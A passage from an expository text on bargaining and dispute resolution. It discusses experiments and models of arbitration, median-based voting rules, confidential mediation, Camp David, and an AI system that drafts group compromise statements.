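Kritikos's bargainers could also predict the award more easily, because they knew the total and an equal split was the obvious standard. In Dickinson's experiment, players knew only their own payoffs, and the instructions suggested a different bargaining range to each side. The formula for the gap between final offers implies that the offers move closer as the arbitrator becomes more predictable. A real pay dispute, with contested facts and no agreed standard, may be closer to Dickinson's experiment in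 this respect, but a real arbitrator reads the offers, as Kritikos's arbitrators did.

Even in this experiment, the chilling effect was weaker than the simple argument predicts. Only one participant under conventional arbitration demanded all 259 units, and that person received slightly less than half. In negotiations that ended in dispute, opening demands averaged 224 units, about the same as the 220 without arbitration. More people made such demands under arbitration, but bargainers in both groups kept conceding at a similar rate.

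Some of the extra disputes would probably occur even if arbitrators never split the difference, because parties lose less from failing to agree when arbitration is available. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, had pairs divide 100 chips twelve times with the same partner. Their computerised arbitrator gave each side 45 chips on average and never more than 50, so an equal split was always at least as good for both. These pairs still learned to agree more slowly than pairs who got nothing after a dispute. A rise in disputes after arbitration is introduced therefore does not by itself show that the parties are exaggerating to influence the award.

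The timing of the final offers matters too. In most experiments the parties negotiate first and submit final offers only if the talks fail. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, also tested the reverse order, in which the parties submit offers and then have a last chance to settle. This is closer to the default rules of the American Arbitration Association, under which the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing. In the experiment, one player knew whether the facts favoured a high or a low award, but the player who would have to pay it did not.

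With a computer as arbitrator, 41% of negotiations ended in dispute under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, 56% did when the talks came before the offers, and 37% did when the offers came first. The difference between 41% and 37% was not statistically significant. When the talks came first under final-offer arbitration, 35% of settlement proposals were too low for either type of opponent to accept in theory, compared with 5% under conventional arbitration. The uninformed player had to work out what the other side would gain by rejecting a proposal and then submitting a final offer, which is hard. The order of events may therefore partly explain why final-offer arbitration did worse in earlier experiments.

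### Averaging several reported positions

Parties have an incentive to exaggerate whenever a rule averages what they say they want, even without an arbitrator. Suppose three parties must agree on one budget between 0 and 100, and their true ideals are 20, 80 and 90. The average is 63.3. The parties at 80 and 90 find this too low and report 100, while the party at 20 finds it too high and reports 0. The result is 66.7, and no party can move it closer to its ideal because each has already gone as far as the scale allows.

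Each unit of exaggeration now moves the result by a third of a unit, or by 1/n with n parties. Exaggeration therefore has less effect in a large group, but it is no less worthwhile if it has no downside. The result also depends on where the scale ends. If the parties could report anything up to 150, the party at 90 would report 150, the party at 80 would report 90, and the budget would be 80.

Taking the median of the reports removes the incentive to misreport. The median of 20, 80 and 90 is 80, which is already ideal for the party at 80. The party at 20 could change the median only by reporting more than 80, and the party at 90 only by reporting less than 80. Either change would move the budget further from that party's ideal. Honesty is therefore each party's best choice whatever the others report, which is a stronger property than the median winning majority votes.

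| Rule | Budget | Distance from 20 | Distance from 80 | Distance from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of honest reports | 63.3 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Average of strategic reports | 66.7 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Median | 80 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

The median gives the smallest total distance, but it is far from the ideal of the party at 20. That party would get the same budget if its ideal were 0 or 79, because the median does not depend on how far away that ideal is or how much the party cares.

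Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that gentler rules can give the same protection against exaggeration. His rules add fixed figures to the reports before taking the median. If three parties report 20, 80 and 90 and the fixed figures are 40 and 60, the median is 60. Moulin proved that any rule that uses only the reported ideals, treats the parties alike, is efficient and never rewards a false report must take the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed figures. Strategic averaging produces the same outcome as one of these rules. Its result of 66.7 is the median of the three true ideals and the fixed figures 33.3 and 66.7, which are the averages when one or two of the three parties report 100 and the rest report 0.

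For two parties, the rule needs one fixed figure, which an arbitrator could set before seeing their reports. If that figure is 50 and the parties report 20 and 80, the result is 50. If they report 60 and 90, the result is 60, because both want more than 50. Neither party can gain by exaggerating, as both could under a midpoint rule.

Like Black's result on majority voting, Moulin's requires each party to like outcomes less the further they are from its ideal in either direction. The council that wants either a finished bridge or none may not meet this condition. Suppose its ideal is 90, but it prefers 10 to 60. If the other parties report 10 and 60, the council gets 60 by honestly reporting 90, but it can get 10, which it prefers, by falsely reporting 0.

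The condition holds for a buyer and a seller. The seller's ideal is the highest possible price and the buyer's is the lowest, so honest reports always lie at the two ends of the scale. The median of those two reports and the arbitrator's figure is therefore the arbitrator's figure. The rule removes the reward for exaggeration, but the arbitrator must find a fair price without any help from the offers.

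With several issues, the parties can take the median on each one separately. No party then gains by misreporting its ideal, as long as its ideal on one issue does not depend on what happens on the others. But this method can miss an obvious compromise. In the earlier example of a budget and a completion date, the three ideals were (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.73). The separate medians give (1, 0), which is 1 away from the first two parties and 1.73 from the third, while the centre of the triangle is 1.155 from each of them.

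## When a mediator's proposal changes the outcome

Unlike an arbitrator's award, which matters because the parties have to obey it, a mediator's proposal is not binding. In most of the theory, the mediator also has no money to offer and knows less than the parties do, so the buyer or seller could have made the same proposal.

Even so, mediation can have large effects. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) cites a trial by Emery and colleagues that randomly selected some parents in contested custody cases for mediation. These parents settled 89% of their cases out of court, compared with 28% in the control group, and took half as long to agree. The trial does not show which part of mediation made the difference, since mediators also acknowledge grievances, calm people down and establish facts that both sides accept.

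A mediator's proposal can itself change the outcome in four ways. It can single out one of several acceptable agreements, let the parties accept a compromise confidentially, remove the suspicion attached to an opponent's offer, and let a party concede without looking weak.

### Choosing one agreement among several

The three towns that could not agree on a hospital site all preferred any site to no hospital. Suppose a mediator proposes the eastern site and everyone believes the proposal is final. That site is worth 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C, so even C accepts. The towns would also have accepted the northern or southern site if they all believed that proposal was final. If C expects the mediator to propose another site, it should refuse the eastern one, because it prefers both of the others.

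A proposal cannot help in this way if no agreement suits everyone, or if the parties already expect a particular settlement. A proposal should help most when the parties disagree about what is fair. Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, in *When Does Mediation Work?*, created such a disagreement in a laboratory experiment. Participants first did a task in which nobody could tell whether effort or luck explained the differences in performance. The results determined what each person would get without a deal, and participants then bargained in pairs.

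In a study whose preliminary results were presented in 2026, some pairs bargained alone, while others received a mediator's recommendation, learned what a mediator considered fair, or saw a recommendation that combined the views of several mediators. Mediation did not systematically produce more agreements, faster agreements or fairer ones. Participants who trusted the mediator did better on all three measures than those who bargained alone, especially with the combined recommendation. But trusting people may also be easier to bargain with, so this comparison does not prove that trust made the proposals work.

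Combined recommendations tended to make outcomes fairer when they lay close to the midpoint of what the two sides thought they deserved, or when neither side's view was very self-serving. A recommendation therefore seems to help most when the parties' ideas of a fair share are already fairly close.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Suppose the seller of the machine insists on 120 and the buyer on 80. Each would gain 60 if the other gave in, and 20 by giving in. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, explain why neither suggests 100, even if both are reasonable.

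In this model, either party may be obstinate, with a probability that both know. An obstinate party always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. A flexible party can pretend to be obstinate. Both parties lose something by waiting, and both can make offers frequently.

A seller that comes down to 100 has shown that it is flexible, while the buyer may still be obstinate, so the buyer can keep insisting on 80. Abreu and Gul prove that when offers are frequent, a party that has revealed its flexibility gives in almost at once. Proposing the midpoint is then no better than accepting the other side's terms. Flexible parties therefore stick to their opening demands and wait, each hoping the other will give in first.

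How long they wait follows from the cost of waiting. If both parties demand a share α of the surplus and lose a fraction r of their gains per month, each must give in at a monthly rate of

r(1 − α)/(2α − 1)

In the sale, α is 0.75. If r is 10%, waiting a month costs the seller about 2 of the 20 it would gain by giving in. A concession by the buyer would raise the seller's gain by 40. The seller is therefore equally willing to wait or give in when the chance of this concession is 2 in 40, or 5% a month. It would give in immediately if the chance were lower and never if it were higher.

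As the months pass without a concession, each party becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. If the initial chance of obstinacy is 10% on each side, a concession remains possible for about 46 months. After that, only obstinate parties are left, and they never agree.

A flexible party in this game expects to gain only 20, the same as it would have got by giving in on the first day. It sometimes gets 60, but on average the losses from delay cancel the benefit. Two flexible parties who split the difference immediately would each gain 40.

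A party benefits from a reputation for obstinacy when it is thought more likely to be obstinate than the other side. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the seller is obstinate and a 10% chance that the buyer is. The buyer then gives in immediately half of the time, and a flexible seller expects to gain 40, while a flexible buyer still expects 20. A party can also strengthen its position by demanding less, because the other side then loses less by accepting.

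Abreu and Gul show that these delays disappear as obstinacy becomes very unlikely, provided each side has many possible demands to choose from, so a mediator then has little delay to remove. The parties share the surplus in inverse proportion to their impatience, so a seller who is half as impatient as the buyer gets two thirds.

### Accepting a compromise in confidence

John Dunlop, a mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, described a common way out of this deadlock. The mediator takes a package to each side separately and asks whether it would accept if the other side did too. If both say yes, the mediator calls a joint meeting and tells them they have a deal. If only one says yes, the mediator doesn't tell the other side about that acceptance.

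Fanning proves that this procedure changes nothing in the model of obstinate and flexible parties, even though it seems to remove the risk of proposing 100 in the sale. If the seller accepts 100 and hears nothing from the mediator, it can conclude that the buyer refused and is therefore probably obstinate. The seller then gives in and sells for 80. A flexible buyer can foresee this, so it does better to refuse the compromise and wait for the seller to give in. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so the parties end up where they would have been without a mediator.

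The procedure can work if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both sides have accepted the compromise. Silence is then weaker evidence that the other side is obstinate, so a party that accepted has less reason to give in afterwards. Messages that get lost or that the mediator misunderstands would have the same effect.

The table applies Fanning's example to the sale, with both sides demanding three quarters of the surplus. It lists the gains a flexible party expects when the mediator announces a deal as often as the procedure allows.

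| Chance that each party is obstinate | Gain without a mediator | Gain with occasional silence | Gain if flexible parties were known | Share of accepted deals that the mediator withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 32 | 35 | 21% |
| 50% | 20 | 24 | 30 | 62% |

If the chance of obstinacy is above about 62%, no amount of silence makes the procedure work at these demands. The parties cannot create the necessary doubt themselves by accepting the compromise only some of the time, because a party that accepted and heard nothing would still know more than one that had not accepted, and would again give in first.

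This result is awkward for mediators because they have to let some good deals fail. A mediator who earned a bonus for every early settlement would be tempted to announce them all, and flexible parties would then stop accepting. Fanning suggests this may help explain why clients typically pay mediators by the hour.

Fanning also works out the best any mediator could do between two parties in identical positions, assuming that flexible parties never demand more than obstinate ones. The later *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (Fanning, 2023) describes the same kind of timing. The mediator asks both sides for their private information immediately but waits before suggesting agreements. The mediator makes a suggestion sooner when both parties are flexible than when one is obstinate, which gives flexible parties a reason to be honest.

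If the parties are neutral towards risk, even the best mediator helps only when the chance that a party is obstinate is smaller than the share each side demands. If that chance is 70%, for example, a mediator can help when both sides demand 75% but not when both demand 60%. Mediation is more useful when the demands are further apart because giving in to a large demand leaves a flexible party with little, so it has more to gain from telling the mediator the truth.

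If the parties dislike risk, a mediator can always help. Without one, a flexible party sometimes gets 60 and sometimes 20, and it would prefer a guaranteed gain in between. A mediator can also help in negotiations over several issues by putting together a package in which each side gets what it values most.

In a 2004 experiment, Linda Babcock and Claudia Landeo tested settlement escrows, in which each side of a lawsuit gives an intermediary a sealed offer. If the offers overlap, the case settles at their midpoint. If they don't, neither side learns what the other offered. The escrow performed better than ordinary bargaining in the experiment. But when an escrow fails, both sides still learn that their offers did not overlap, so it does not completely hide a refusal.

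### Compromises between parties who cannot give in

In Fanning's model, at least one flexible party can always accept the other side's demand, so the compromise only saves time. Confidential acceptance is more useful when neither party can agree to the other's terms. Suppose the seller needs at least 90 for the machine and the buyer would pay at most 110. If the seller insists on 120 and the buyer on 80, neither can accept the other's price, but each would gain 10 at a price of 100.

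Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics (2003), in *Mediation*, study such parties. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each party knows its own reservation value but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Only a limited number of settlements are possible, such as a few round prices.
- Delay reduces the value of any settlement to both parties.
- Each party tells the mediator in confidence what it would currently accept, and may concede further but never withdraw a concession.
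- The mediator says nothing until the two positions meet.

A party can concede to the mediator without weakening its position because the other side sees nothing until there is a deal. This makes compromise possible but does not guarantee it. In one equilibrium, each party ignores the mediator and waits for the other to accept its full demand, as it would have without mediation.

An equilibrium with compromises exists only if few enough parties could accept giving in completely. Otherwise a party does better by skipping the compromise and holding out for the best terms. This is why the simple procedure can work here but fails in Fanning's model. The compromise produces deals between parties who would otherwise never have agreed, and these deals can make up for what a party loses by revealing that it is flexible.

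Adding more possible compromises can reduce the parties' welfare. In one example, the parties divide a sum of 1, and each of the two extreme settlements gives one side 0.75 and the other 0.25. Each party's reservation value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.1875 and 0.75. Welfare, as the paper measures it, is 0.034 if only the extremes are available and 0.095 if the parties can also choose an even split. It falls to 0.063 with three compromises and to 0.034 with seven.

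Each additional compromise lets more pairs eventually agree, but it gives everyone another point at which to stop conceding and wait. Jarque and colleagues conclude that the mediator should announce in advance which settlements are available. In this example, the mediator would do best to offer the midpoint and refuse to adjust it.

Fanning points out that it is unclear how much of this benefit comes from mediation. The comparison is with a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in, but unmediated parties with private reservation values can have other equilibria, some much more efficient. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also still applies with a mediator, because the parties reveal information by waiting, and the delay makes an agreement worth less to them.

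A mediator may also influence what the parties think a deal is worth. In Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Mediation Design*, the mediator gives the buyer and the seller "reality checks" by controlling what each learns about its own valuation, and then proposes a price. To do this, the mediator must be able to provide information the parties lack, so confidentiality alone is not enough.

### When a mediator does as well as an arbitrator

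In a dispute between states, each side may know its own strength but not the other's. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find in *Mediation and Peace* that, under their assumptions, a mediator in such a dispute loses nothing by being unable to enforce a settlement.

Two parties dispute a sum, and fighting destroys part of it. Each is strong or weak with a known probability, independently of the other. If they fight, parties of equal strength expect equal shares of what remains, while a strong party expects more than a weak one. A strong party would rather fight a weak opponent than accept half of the original sum. The mediator is neutral, has no private information, and wants to minimise the chance of a fight. The mediator can also commit in advance to quitting after certain reports from the parties, and quitting leads to a fight.

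Suppose the sum is 100 and a fight reduces it to 70. Two equal parties would get 35 each, and a strong party would take all 70 from a weak one. If half of all parties are strong, a strong party expects 52.5 from fighting and will reject an even split. The best mediator and the best arbitrator would respond to confidential reports as follows.

| Reports | Mediator's proposal | Arbitrator's award |
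|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 | 62.5–37.5 |
| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise none | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise none |

The arbitrator's award of 62.5 has to be binding, because a strong party that knows its opponent is weak would rather fight for 70. The mediator avoids this problem by proposing 70 in some cases and 50 in others, which also averages 62.5. A strong party accepts 50 because it cannot tell whether its opponent is weak. Given the probabilities in the table, the opponent is weak with probability 3/7, so fighting would bring 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50.

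The proposals also give a weak party no reason to lie. If it tells the truth, it gets 50 from a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 from a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it gets an average of 62.5 from a weak opponent, but against a strong one it gets 50 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so its overall average is still 43.75. Without the mediator's threat to quit, a weak party would always claim to be strong.

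Both the mediator and the arbitrator prevent 87.5% of fights under these rules. If the parties reported their strength to each other, at most 80% of encounters would end peacefully. A strong party would know when its opponent was weak and would always demand 70. Two parties who both claimed to be strong would then have to fight 80% of the time, instead of 50%, to keep weak parties from lying about their strength.

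With these payoffs, a mediator does better than direct talks only if between 40% and 57% of parties are strong. Above 57%, strong parties accept an even split anyway, because their opponent is likely to be strong too. Below 40%, direct talks can do as well as mediation if the parties use a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss, to decide when the talks fail.

Whether confidential mediation helps also depends on the kind of private information each side holds. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for it when each side was uncertain about the other's cost of fighting. Knowing that the other side has a high cost does not change what a party would gain from a fight, so the mediator has less to withhold.

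Fanning, by contrast, finds that in the model of obstinate parties, an arbitrator who could impose terms would do much better than a mediator, and could achieve full efficiency in some cases where a mediator cannot help at all. Both results can be right because refusing a proposal has different consequences in the two models. In Hörner and colleagues' model, it leads to an immediate fight, while Fanning's parties can keep waiting for the other side to give in. A mediator's lack of power therefore seems to matter more when a refusal does not end the talks.

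### A mediator in the laboratory

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested Hörner and colleagues' theory with the payoffs used above. They ran 12 sessions with 12 subjects each, most of them students. In six sessions, each subject had a one in two chance of being strong in any round, and in the other six the chance was one in three.

Subjects played 20 rounds in which they sent messages about their strength directly to their opponent and then made demands. In another 20 rounds, they sent these messages to a computer instead, which followed the best possible mediation rule. The researchers explained the rule and displayed it on a screen throughout. Subjects met a new, randomly chosen opponent in each round, and half of the sessions used the computer first.

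| | Half of subjects strong | One third strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak subjects who admitted weakness to their opponent | 31% | 30% |
| Weak subjects who admitted weakness to the computer | 57% | 64% |
| Peaceful outcomes with direct messages | 57% | 49% |
| Peaceful outcomes with the computer | 55% | 46% |
| Peaceful outcomes predicted with the computer | 87.5% | 77.8% |

Weak subjects were much more honest with the mediator, as the theory predicts, but peace was no more common. One reason is that many of them still lied. As a result, both subjects in a pair claimed to be strong more often than if everyone had been honest, which made the computer mediator quit more often.

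The other main problem was that strong subjects rejected proposals. When half of the subjects were strong, the strong subjects who had reported their strength honestly turned down more than a third of the even splits the computer offered them. In theory, they should be indifferent between accepting and fighting, so even a few lies are enough to make fighting the better choice. If one weak subject in ten claims to be strong, a strong subject who is offered an even split is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting is worth about 50.3 instead of 50.

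That difference is tiny, but it has a large effect once strong subjects expect one another to respond to it. A strong party that expects strong opponents to reject the even split will have to fight them whatever it answers, so its answer matters only against a weak opponent, from whom it could take 70. Every strong party should therefore reject the even split. Strong subjects nevertheless accepted just under 60% of such offers, which kept peace more common than this reasoning predicts. Only five of the 72 subjects in these sessions always behaved as the most peaceful equilibrium requires.

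When only a third of subjects were strong, the best mediation rule did not depend on uncertainty about the opponent, and this problem did not arise. But strong subjects often sent false messages and then rejected the proposals they received. In theory, they could expect 70 from a weak opponent and 35 from a strong one whether or not they told the truth.

Subjects also acted as mediators, earning 60 if both sides accepted their proposal, 40 if they quit, and 20 if either side refused. Peace was less common than in direct talks, at 50% when half of the subjects were strong and 40% when a third were. An untrained mediator who never meets the same people again has no reputation to protect, and the parties have little reason to believe the mediator will follow a fixed rule for quitting.

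The experiment supports the claim that people reveal more in confidence. It gives much less support to the idea that a mediator can turn this information into agreements by making each party exactly indifferent. A practical mediation rule would need to leave the parties some margin for error, even if that lowered the chance of peace in theory.

### Whose proposal it is

People may dislike a proposal simply because their opponent made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described a Cold War survey that asked Americans about a plan to reduce nuclear arms. When the interviewers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was only 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and 80% when they attributed it to neutral experts.

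Some suspicion is reasonable, because opponents usually propose what suits them. In the sale of the machine, if the seller suggests late delivery, the buyer may suspect that early delivery would cost the seller very little. The buyer would not have this reason for doubt if the same suggestion came from a mediator who knew nothing about the seller's costs. Attributing a proposal to a mediator cannot help if the buyer believes the mediator is passing on the seller's wishes, and it makes little difference when both sides can easily check what the proposal is worth to them, as with a simple division of money.

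A mediator's suggestion can also make conceding less embarrassing. In a 1970 experiment by Dean Pruitt and Douglas Johnson, students negotiating against a programmed opponent conceded more when a mediator suggested a settlement, and conceding was less likely to make them see themselves as weak. In Fanning's model, a party worries about what its opponent will conclude, but negotiators may want to save face even when the opponent would learn nothing new, for example in front of the union members or voters they represent. The benefit disappears if these people blame the negotiator for accepting the mediator's terms.

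Some real mediators are more effective than others. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of negotiations between businesses over used cars, in which an employee of a third company talked to both sides by phone. The best-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. They succeeded by helping buyers and sellers agree faster rather than by persuading those who disagreed to keep negotiating.

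*Mediation in Bargaining*, the earlier version by Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2020), reports that mediators were assigned to cases almost at random, so differences between them are unlikely to reflect easier cases. It also reports that more experienced mediators did better. Because every negotiation had a mediator, the data show that the choice of mediator matters, but not how the same businesses would have done on their own. The data also don't separate the four effects of a proposal from ordinary skill on the phone.

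### Confidential consent from many parties

All of these models have two parties. With more parties, the mediator's silence reveals less about any one of them, but a deal also requires more acceptances. Suppose each party independently refuses a compromise with probability 25%. The table shows what a party that has accepted can conclude if the mediator announces nothing.

| Number of parties | Chance that everyone accepts | Chance that a particular other party refused, given silence |
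|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 100% |
| 3 | 42% | 57% |
| 10 | 6% | 27% |

In a group of ten, a mediator's silence barely changes a party's opinion of any one of the others. The group's size therefore creates some of the doubt that Fanning's mediator has to create by withholding deals. But a take-it-or-leave-it proposal will rarely satisfy all ten, so a mediator usually has to find out what is wrong with it and propose something else.

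### One text that everyone criticises

Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised a method called the single negotiating text. The mediator writes a draft and asks the parties to criticise it, but not to accept it. The mediator keeps revising the draft and asking for more criticism until they can find no further improvement, and then asks the parties to accept or reject the final draft.

When a mediator writes the draft, the parties have no offers of their own to give up, so nobody has to decide what counts as a concession among several rival offers. A party also reveals less by criticising a draft than by proposing an alternative, because a party that objects to one clause has not said that it would accept the rest.

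Harri Ehtamo and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical procedure, the method of improving directions. It applies to issues that can vary continuously, such as a budget or a date. The mediator starts from a tentative agreement and asks each party in which direction it would most like to move. The mediator uses the answers to calculate a direction that benefits everyone. Each party then says how far it would like to go in that direction, and the mediator moves the tentative agreement to the nearest of these points. The mediator repeats these steps until no direction is better for all the parties.

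In the earlier example, three parties had ideal combinations of budget and completion date at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.73). Suppose the first draft is (1, −1), where −1 is an earlier date than anyone wants. The average of the parties' preferred directions points straight towards a later date. The first two parties want to stop at (1, 0), while the third would continue to (1, 1.73), so the new draft is (1, 0). All three are now closer to their ideals. The procedure ends there because no move can bring both of the first two parties closer still.

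A different first draft can lead to a very different agreement. If the mediator starts at (1, 3), everyone wants an earlier date, and the third party is the first to ask for a stop, at (1, 1.73). That point is the third party's ideal, while the other two are each 2 away from theirs. The method finds agreements on the Pareto frontier, but the mediator's first draft affects who benefits most. If that draft is inside the triangle, no revision can help all three parties, so the method leaves it unchanged.

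The same limit applies to texts that people write. Redrafting can remove clauses that hurt one side without helping another. Once only real conflicts are left, every change makes somebody worse off, and the parties need some other reason to accept the draft.

### Camp David and the plastics treaty

The best-known use of a single text was at Camp David in September 1978. President Jimmy Carter and the American delegation took successive drafts to Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who spent little time negotiating face to face. After 13 days and about 23 drafts, they agreed on a framework that led to a peace treaty the following year. Israel would return the Sinai peninsula, and Egypt would keep much of it demilitarised. This gave Egypt its land and Israel more security, while halving the territory would have given neither side what it wanted most.

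The United States was a powerful mediator at Camp David, so the case does not show what a text can do on its own. The United States offered to help Israel replace the airbases it would lose in Sinai, and both Israel and Egypt had reason to expect American support if they agreed. Hörner and colleagues similarly point out that when states mediate, a country such as the United States is neither powerless nor entirely neutral.

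By contrast, a compromise draft from the chair failed to bring agreement on a global treaty against plastic pollution, which more than 180 countries were negotiating by consensus in Geneva in August 2025. The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, presented the draft near the end of the session. Countries that wanted limits on plastic production rejected it because it left those limits out, while oil-producing countries objected to other parts. A revised text did not win consensus either, and the session ended without a treaty.

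Both cases began with a third party's draft, but under very different conditions. Carter had to satisfy two leaders, could meet each in private, and revised the text many times. The chair in Geneva had to satisfy far more governments and presented a compromise late in the talks, when there was little time to respond to criticism. The main dispute in Geneva was also over whether the treaty should limit production at all. A draft without limits matched the position of the governments that opposed them, and those governments would have objected to a draft that included limits.

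Comparisons across many conflicts cannot show how much mediators contribute. Fanning cites a study by Dixon of international disputes between 1947 and 1982, in which mediated disputes were 47% less likely to escalate and 24% more likely to end peacefully than those without any conflict management. But governments may have called in mediators for disputes that were easier to resolve, or only once the two sides were already willing to settle.

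### Compromises drafted by AI

Language models can produce new drafts much faster than human mediators. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of the "Habermas Machine", which worked much like a single negotiating text. Participants in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a joint statement, then revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. But they were looking for a statement they could endorse, with no surplus to divide and no deal affecting them that they could veto. A neutral summary may help less when parties have firm demands, and it did not help the language-model negotiators in Andric's experiment.
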